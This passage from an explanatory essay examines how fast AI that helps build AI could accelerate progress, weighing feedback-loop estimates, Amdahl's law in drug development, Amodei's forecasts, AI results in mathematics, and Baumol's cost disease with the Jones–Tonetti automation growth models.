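| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, by staff's own estimate | about 4 times | survey of Anthropic staff |
| Productivity with AI, by technical workers' own estimate | 1.4 to 2 times | survey by METR, which tests AI systems |
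| AI research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Daily spending on coding agents, median researcher | near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the last comes from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes. Cunningham and colleagues collected the other three.

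The rise is steep on every measure that has a trend, but none of them measures how much faster AI is improving. OpenAI's figure is a cost. More code is progress only if it is useful, and faster coding speeds up only part of the job. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, research overall becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Consistent with this, Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model. That finding is also self-reported, though the company had less reason to exaggerate here.

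Surveys can mislead because people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial of early 2025 AI tools, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, warns that staff surveys of this kind are hard to calibrate. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI speeds up research substantially before it can do all of it. A low score for full automation therefore does not prove that the speed-up is small.

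### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine researchers who are mostly economists, tried to work out whether these gains are enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three numbers, and self-sustaining acceleration requires a product above 1:

1. The return to research, meaning the percentage by which AI becomes more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put it at 1. (In Jones's equation this is λ/β, so a value of 1 means that r is also 1.)
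2. The extra research effort that comes from more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. The gain in capability from more efficient AI. They put it at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

The first and third numbers multiply to 6.5, so the second has to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

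Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only 4.4% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold.

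At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.6. An outside improvement of 1% then leads to roughly another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The next table shows the total for other strengths. Its totals hold only if the strength stays constant, which it probably won't.

| Strength of the loop | Total gain from an initial 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% |
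| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

AI that helps to build AI can therefore greatly increase progress without setting off an explosion. But total progress rises steeply as the strength of the feedback loop nears 1, so strengthening the loop modestly could increase the total a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, because each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

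Their answer also depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast AI is becoming more efficient. They use threefold a year but list other estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With their other numbers unchanged, a tenfold rate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point. The fourfold productivity gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain still would not. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, however, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

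In July, two members of the group wrote that the calibration in an earlier version of the paper was very loose and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

Even a loop that starts out stronger than 1 might not stay above 1. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, because agents have so far mostly found the low-hanging fruit, the easiest improvements. Their early gains are therefore weak evidence of how much further they can improve an algorithm. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the chip better. Progress could come in a spurt that ends when AI has made the improvements it is good at.

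Computing power could also limit the loop. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers but no extra chips might have far more ideas than it could test. Many past improvements also worked best on very large models, so better methods might help little without more computing power. The evidence on how far researchers can substitute for computing power is inconclusive.

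The wider economy could relieve this shortage, since more capable AI brings in more money to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this larger loop out of their estimate, partly because it works more slowly. Including it would make acceleration more likely.

Forecasts differ partly because some are about automation and others are about acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with efficiency, would triple by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with the superforecasters', because AI could build its own successors without tripling that growth if each one were only slightly better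 or took months to train.

An acceleration might also stay within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in work that computers can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. AI could then get better at designing AI faster and faster, while its usefulness in a hospital or on a building site improved no faster than before.

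## How far greater intelligence speeds up science, medicine and engineering

The largest changes in Kurzweil's forecast are very long lives, cheap manufacture of almost anything, and brains joined to computers. All of them need physical technology that nobody has built. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how Kurzweil hopes to bring back his dead father. An AI would send tiny robots to collect DNA from around the grave, then send more into Kurzweil's brain to recover his memories of his father. The forecasters expected machine intelligence to quickly work out how to make such robots.

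### Simulation instead of trial and error

Vinge argued from a comparison between natural selection and human thought. Natural selection can test a design only on living animals, so, in his words, "the world acts as its own simulator", whereas people can run the simulation in their heads. Machines would run such simulations faster still, so he expected developments that had seemed a million years away to arrive in the next century. He also imagined a mind that worked like a person's but a million times faster, which could fit about 2,700 years of thought into a day.

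The argument holds where the simulation is accurate. The rules of chess are fully known, so a program can learn as much from a simulated game as from a real one. Engineers know the equations of airflow nearly as well. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 around 1980, but only 11 for the later 787, because computers had already ruled out most of the bad ones. Yet the 787 took seven and a half years from launch to its first passenger flight, while the 767 took about four. The comparison is imperfect, because the 787 was more ambitious, with a new kind of structure, and had a troublesome supply chain, but faster wing testing didn't make the aircraft programme as a whole faster.

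Biology is harder to simulate because so many of its rules are unknown. If a model of an ageing cell leaves out an important reaction, its results will be wrong however fast it runs.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly accepts that a machine smarter than people may well exist by 2045. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he asks what would happen the next day and answers "not much". "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems such as cancer and ageing. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading the literature, because researchers haven't yet collected the data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but researchers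 still have to check them against the real process, which runs at its own pace.

Kelly underestimates how much people can discover by thinking about existing data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a link between two groups of medical papers. Some reported that fish oil made blood flow more easily, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers, had unusually thick blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial published in 1989 gave his idea some support. An AI that had read all the published research might find thousands of such links, although doctors would still have to test each one on patients.

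A lack of data limits how far greater intelligence can speed up science. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous AI researcher, criticises people who imagine a superintelligence drawing impossible conclusions from almost no data. If two theories predict the same result for every experiment done so far, a more intelligent mind can't tell from those results which is true, but it may think of a cheaper experiment to distinguish them.

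Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins from laboratories by email, and mixes them two days later into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Part of this has happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and researchers can now design new proteins on a computer and order them by post. No self-building nanotechnology has followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool and not a superhuman mind, but it suggests that protein folding was only one of many obstacles.

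Kelly's argument works well against an overnight Singularity but has much less bearing on a change over twenty years. He himself expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly.

### Chaos and exponential costs

Mathematics limits how much greater intelligence can help with some problems, such as predicting chaotic systems. Small errors in these systems grow exponentially, so each extra day of prediction requires the starting measurement to be more precise by a constant factor. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days, and a billion times more precisely by 60. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest, which would limit forecasts to a few weeks however precise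 the measurements were.

Chaos limits prediction more than it limits engineering. Nobody can forecast every swirl of air around a wing, but engineers can still design aircraft that fly because they need to know only the average lift and allow a margin of safety. A medicine can also work without anyone predicting the path of each molecule in the patient's blood.

A second limit is that some problems require exponentially more computation as they grow. Checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more choices in the same time. If science consisted of such searches, enormous gains in machine intelligence would produce small gains in discovery.

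Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this argument rests on many doubtful premises and ignores the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. People also often don't face the worst case. In 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although checking every route would have been hopeless. For most practical work, a route 1% longer would have been good enough.

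The limit may be weaker than computer scientists believed. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain puzzles of this kind always take exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis matters in fields from computational biology to databases, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Two of the three specialists leading the checks of the claim helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. A disproof could matter a great deal or hardly at all. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power of √n, for example, where n is the number of choices, a computer that could handle 900 choices would handle 3,600 after becoming a billion times faster. But an algorithm that is faster in theory can still be too slow for any problem of ordinary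 size.

### Amdahl's law and the ten-year drug

Kelly's objection comes down to the same kind of bottleneck that slows AI research. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued for it in 1967. If a share p of a job's time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that a new drug takes ten years, of which three go on thinking and seven on experiments and trials. If AI makes the thinking infinitely fast, seven years remain, and the speed-up is 10/7, or about 1.4. A mind ten times as fast as a person's already gets most of that gain, cutting the total to 7.3 years.

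That split is only an illustration. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for the real stages in a 2010 article, "How to Improve R&D Productivity":

| Stage | Years | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety and dose in people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works | 2.5 | 34% |
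| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| **Total** | **13.5** | **about 4%** |

If the first stage took no time, the whole process would still take nine years, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Even that overstates the gain from faster thinking alone, since chemists spend much of the first stage making and testing molecules.

But the last column shows another way for intelligence to help. About two-thirds of the drugs that enter Phase II fail there, often because blocking the chosen target doesn't help the patient. If better understanding doubled the success rate at that stage, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, though each would take as long as before. Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but many projects can still run at once if there are enough laboratories and patients.

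The waiting time isn't fixed either. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Faster thinking could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. The trials went quickly because governments paid for stages to overlap and so many people were catching the disease. The design was quick because researchers had spent decades developing the underlying methods, and greater intelligence might have shortened that work.

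### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants. He thinks this would add more than a little to progress but would not transform the world within days.

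Amodei's main idea is the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much a bit more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force with plenty of pilots but no spare planes gains nothing from another pilot. He thinks science could be short of time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed, or of data, as in particle physics. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Physics, the law, habits and the duty not to harm people also rule out some shortcuts.

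Even so, he guesses that such an AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speed-up. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing. A few researchers make these discoveries, often several each and often with little money, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, AIs could pursue many at once.

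CRISPR is a less convincing example than it looks. Nobody understood what the system was for until 2005, when researchers matched its DNA to that of viruses, which was possible only because others had sequenced enough viruses. Researchers still had to show that it protected bacteria and find its remaining parts. A genius in 1990 might have saved some of the 25 years, but not all of them. Amodei's estimate also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as much as the major discoveries. If those discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, making ten times as many discoveries would speed up overall progress only 5.5 times. Five to ten years would then bring 28 to 55 years of progress.

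In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both would mean progress at least a hundred times as fast as usual. He treats them differently because he thinks the obstacle is an initial delay. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, but after a few years a great many results could arrive together.

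Drug trials are the hardest part of this to believe. A tenfold speed-up would cut Paul's 13.5 years of development to about 16 months, and Amodei does expect each drug to take about a year. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. He is partly right, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients if a drug's effect is twice as large. But a large effect doesn't make a slow disease appear any sooner, and researchers would still have to follow patients for three years to find a side effect that takes that long to appear.

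Amodei expects the limits to loosen with time because AI can be used to reduce them. It could develop cell cultures that replace animal tests, build instruments that collect missing data, or find models that predict more reliably what a drug will do in people. This is a good argument against treating the seven years in the first example as fixed. If AI made the thinking instant and halved the rest, the drug would take three and a half years, a speed-up of 2.9 times instead of 1.4. But he offers little evidence of how quickly the limits would loosen. New test methods also need to be tested themselves, and regulators have to trust them.

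Other people find Amodei too cautious. In comments on *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong, several readers object that he seems to assume AI will stop not far above the best humans. One argues that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and nanotechnology perhaps further. Another expects that, if AI beats the top experts in 2027, an all-out effort could raise energy production more than ten-billionfold by 2035, to about a million times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Amodei accepts that AI will probably help to build better AI, but he thinks it will affect other sciences less than people imagine, because factors besides intelligence will limit progress. The robots are a serious objection to his view. Nanotechnology is a weaker one, since somebody would first have to develop it through the slow experiments it is supposed to replace.

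### Mathematics, which needs no laboratory

If experiments are the main thing slowing science down, AI should make the fastest progress in mathematics, which doesn't depend on them, and in 2026 it did. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten more results. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluids can break down. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write and check a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each logical step.

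In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related results, which it announced in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, while the Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

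These claims need some caution. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that the company revised another fourteen. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also says that people should treat the claim about single agents as unverified until they can repeat the results with the model.

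A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, although Hansen thinks it does solve the problem. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

Experts also disagree about how original the work is. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result by GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and describes the model's strength as patience in assembling pieces. Swanson did this kind of work with fish oil, and a great deal of useful science consists of it, though it may be less impressive than a new theory.

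Even in mathematics, human understanding soon became the slow step. Some of the manuscripts are so badly written that specialists can't follow them. In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it. A computer can check a proof without understanding it, so other AIs can build on the result at once, but people have to learn the ideas before they can use them.

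Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's progress in math could speed up medicine and engineering. Sometimes it will, particularly through better algorithms, but many famous math problems are known for their difficulty rather than their practical importance. Engineers were already designing aircraft with approximate solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, and physicists were already using Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments.

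### AI in biology and medicine

AI has made large gains in biology where the data already existed. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured over five decades. No such collection exists for most questions about disease, so a fast AI would have to wait while people or robots built one.

Experience with AI-designed drugs suggests that faster design still leaves years of testing. In 2019, Insilico Medicine began a project that used AI to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for safety testing, much less than usual. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the first small trial of whether the drug works. Among 71 patients treated for twelve weeks, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while those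 on a placebo lost a little. Six years after the project began, the drug still faced larger trials.

A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of drugs discovered with AI had passed Phase I trials, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% had succeeded in Phase II, roughly the same as for other drugs, although the sample was very small. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. There is less evidence that it can predict which molecules will cure people, and improving those predictions would do the most to increase the number of new medicines.

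These results come from AI much weaker than Amodei assumes, so they can't refute his forecast. They do show mathematics moving from a handful of results to hundreds within six months, which is less time than a typical drug takes to get through one phase of trials.

### Machines that build with molecules

Kurzweil's ideas about tiny robots and cheap manufacturing go back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These machines would build objects by guiding molecules into place. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize winner, argued in 2001 that they couldn't work. He said an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction at once to control it, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they moved.

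Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that every living cell already contains a molecular assembler, the ribosome, which builds proteins. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that biological machines work in water and so can't make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler said his machines would position molecules mechanically and wouldn't need a liquid. Neither had an experiment that could settle the dispute. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such a system would be, and recommended more laboratory work.

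Chemists can now fold DNA into chosen shapes, and physicists can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but nobody has made a general-purpose assembler. If Smalley was right, more intelligence won't produce one, and nanotechnology can achieve less than forecast. If Drexler was right, AI might find a workable design much sooner than people would, but it would still have to build the first crude machines with today's tools.

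Work on connecting brains to computers has got further. A small number of paralysed people can control a computer through electrodes that surgeons have placed in or on their brains, but this is far short of robots in the capillaries that multiply a healthy person's intelligence. Amodei thinks copying a whole mind into software is possible in principle but probably out of reach in the five to ten years he considers.

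### Longer lives

No treatment has yet been shown to slow human ageing as a whole. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice, even when treatment began late in life. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. Nobody knows whether the drug would do the same for people. The longest-lived person on record is still Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen more slowly since 1990, and they consider radical life extension in this century implausible unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

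Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan. He points out that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century and suggests that a compressed twenty-first century could continue the trend. He concedes that curing diseases and slowing ageing are biologically different. The difference is large, because much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, while most further gains have to come from extending the lives of people who are already old.

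Ageing is also where calendar time matters most. Even a drug that stopped it completely would probably take years to test. A trial might give the drug to half of a group of 10,000 people aged 70, whose risk of dying starts at 2% a year and normally doubles every eight years. After one year, about 103 untreated people and 99 treated people would have died, a difference that chance could easily produce. After five years the figures would be about 588 and 476, which would be convincing. A drug that made people biologically younger would show its effect sooner. A reliable blood test for ageing could also shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to prove that it predicts who lives longer. Without such a test, if an AI discovered a drug that stopped ageing in 2045, doctors would need until about 2050 to be confident from the death rates that it worked.

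## Why tasks that stay slow limit growth in output

Faster discovery raises world output only to the extent that it improves the things people find hard to do without. Some of the work needed to produce those things has barely changed in centuries, and since the 1960s economists have studied how such work affects growth.

### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol and William Bowen, two Princeton economists, wanted to know why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. A string quartet takes four players about as long to perform today as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker makes many times as much per hour. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or hardly anyone would become a musician. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If factory productivity and all wages grow by 3% a year, while quartets never become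 more efficient, the price of a concert relative to manufactured goods is 4.4 times as high after fifty years.

Baumol expected the same in teaching, nursing and other work where the worker's time is a large part of what the customer buys. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The name is a bit misleading, because people whose wages have risen can afford at least as many concerts as before.

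Total output grows more slowly when some tasks never become more productive. Suppose half of all workers make goods, the other half provide care, and people want the two in fixed proportions. If productivity doubles every decade in goods but never changes in care, workers have to move into care to keep the proportions. Output rises by 33% in the first decade, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, by which time 89% of workers provide care. Total output can never more than double, however productive the goods workers become.

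Most people who hear a quartet today hear a recording, which costs almost nothing to copy. The more willing people are to accept substitutes like this, the less the slow work limits growth.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure that willingness with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in how much people use of one thing relative to another when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and manufactured goods become 10% cheaper compared with care, people use about 5% more goods for each hour of care. The price fell by more than the quantity rose, so goods take a smaller share of spending and care takes a larger one. This happens whenever σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, spending moves towards whatever is improving fastest.

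In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this idea to study AI. In their model, output combines many tasks, and automation means that machines take over tasks from people. A common formula for combining the tasks is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. If σ is below 1, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so the term for a task shrinks towards zero as more of the task gets done. The terms for the slow tasks, or weak links, keep total output finite.

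When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula works like Amdahl's law, with tasks in place of the stages of a job. In the next table, σ is 0.5, fast tasks account for 85% of income at the start, and slow tasks never improve.

| Amount of the fast tasks done | Total output | Share of spending on the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 64% |
| 100 times | 6.3 | 95% |
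| 1,000 times | 6.6 | 99% |
| A billion times | 6.7 | almost 100% |

In an economy like this, raising the multiplier from a thousand to a billion adds less than 1% to output, so it makes no practical difference whether Kurzweil's multiplier is a million or a billion.

### What free work would add

Suppose that tasks earning a share s of all income become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves a share 1 − s of it. Output then rises by the factor

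(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

This assumes that the people and equipment that used to do the free tasks now do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and as much equipment. Output rises by that factor as well, so the total is

(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

The table applies both formulas, and none of its rows is a prediction.

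| Share of income earned by tasks that become free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everybody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 85% | 2.3 | 15 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The 2% row roughly matches the software industry's share of the economy. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that infinite software would make the United States only 2% richer. His rule is that output rises by the factor 1/(1 − s), where s is the industry's share of the economy, so the gain from a small industry is about equal to s. The rule follows from the first formula if σ is 0.5 and nobody moves, and from the second if σ is zero and everybody moves, as in the example of goods and care.

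Whether workers are assumed to move to the remaining tasks can matter more than the value of σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay, in which output rises by 19% when AI replaces all cognitive labour, taken to be half of the economy's inputs. The first formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2, while the second gives 138%. The lower figure depends on every former office worker staying idle for good, which would be a social disaster and is an odd assumption for estimating what an economy could produce.

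People do move between tasks, at least within their own jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes Dario Amodei's remark that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and spends the time on strategy and understanding the client. Changing occupation is harder, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a week. The truth probably lies between the two formulas, and closer to the second after a decade or two than after a year.

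### Evidence that σ is below 1

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Jones thinks these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next such invention. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

Computers are the best test, because no other important product has improved so much. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Payments for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% of American business income to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and have since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use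 far more computing than they did in 2000 but spend a smaller share of income on it, as expected if σ is below 1.

Other estimates are similar. Economists who have measured how easily firms replace labour with machines mostly find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower, because those estimates include cases where a machine took over a whole task. They settle on 0.3.

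All of this evidence comes from periods when machines couldn't do most of the remaining tasks at any price. It also tends to miss changes such as the shift from concerts to recordings, in which people replaced the product rather than one step in making it. σ may therefore be higher than 0.3 over several decades, although the record of computers makes a value above 1 hard to believe.

### Measuring past automation

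*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much of past growth came from automation. It uses official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023 and on farming from 1950 to 2021. Its data on computers, motor vehicles, retail and software run from 1987 to 2017.

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so researchers had ChatGPT's research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do by hand. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

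Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking.

They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. After accounting for education, people have hardly improved. A graduate today without a computer is probably not much quicker at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

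They then calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Better tractors and calculators would have added less and less to output, because the tasks still done by hand would have limited it. If this is right, growth depends much more on how many kinds of work machines can do than on how well they do the work they already have.

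The result is only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates, and Jones and Tonetti describe the measurement as "heroic". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the lower bound falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also put the advantage of machines across industries at 5 points or more in their January draft, but at 3 or more by March. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti warn that the figures may change again.

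### A slow future and a fast one

To make forecasts, Jones and Tonetti turn the model into a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and this raises output, a fixed share of which pays for the research that produces new ideas. Research is made up of tasks, so it has weak links too.

They run the loop twice. In the slow case, machines keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where the advantage is 9.5 points. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere". His slides from May 2026 have the newest results:

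| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with the old trend | 1.15 | infinite |

(The infinite figure comes from the March version of the paper, and it applies only if machines can eventually do everything that matters.)

In the slow case, a person born in 2020 would be only 15% richer at forty than if AI had made no difference to growth. In the fast case, growth reaches 13% in 2040 and averages roughly 25% a year through the 2040s, which is close to explosive. The weak links delay explosive growth by some decades but don't prevent it.

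The dates in the fast case already fail to match events, because it starts from growth of 4.7% in 2020 and the American economy has grown much more slowly than that. It is better to count from whenever machines in general begin to improve like chips. Growth would reach 13% about twenty years after that, and the explosion would come within forty years.

The two cases differ in the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up until output reaches infinity, but if it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the growth rate of the population. With n at 1%, the slow case would settle at 19% a year, but only after centuries. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, and with n at zero the formula gives no long-run growth, so 19% isn't a realistic forecast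 even for the distant future.

Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their own work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow case, the two paths look the same for about 75 years. Whether machines can ever do the last few tasks, such as running a kindergarten, therefore makes almost no difference to people alive today, but how quickly machines take over ordinary tasks before then does matter.

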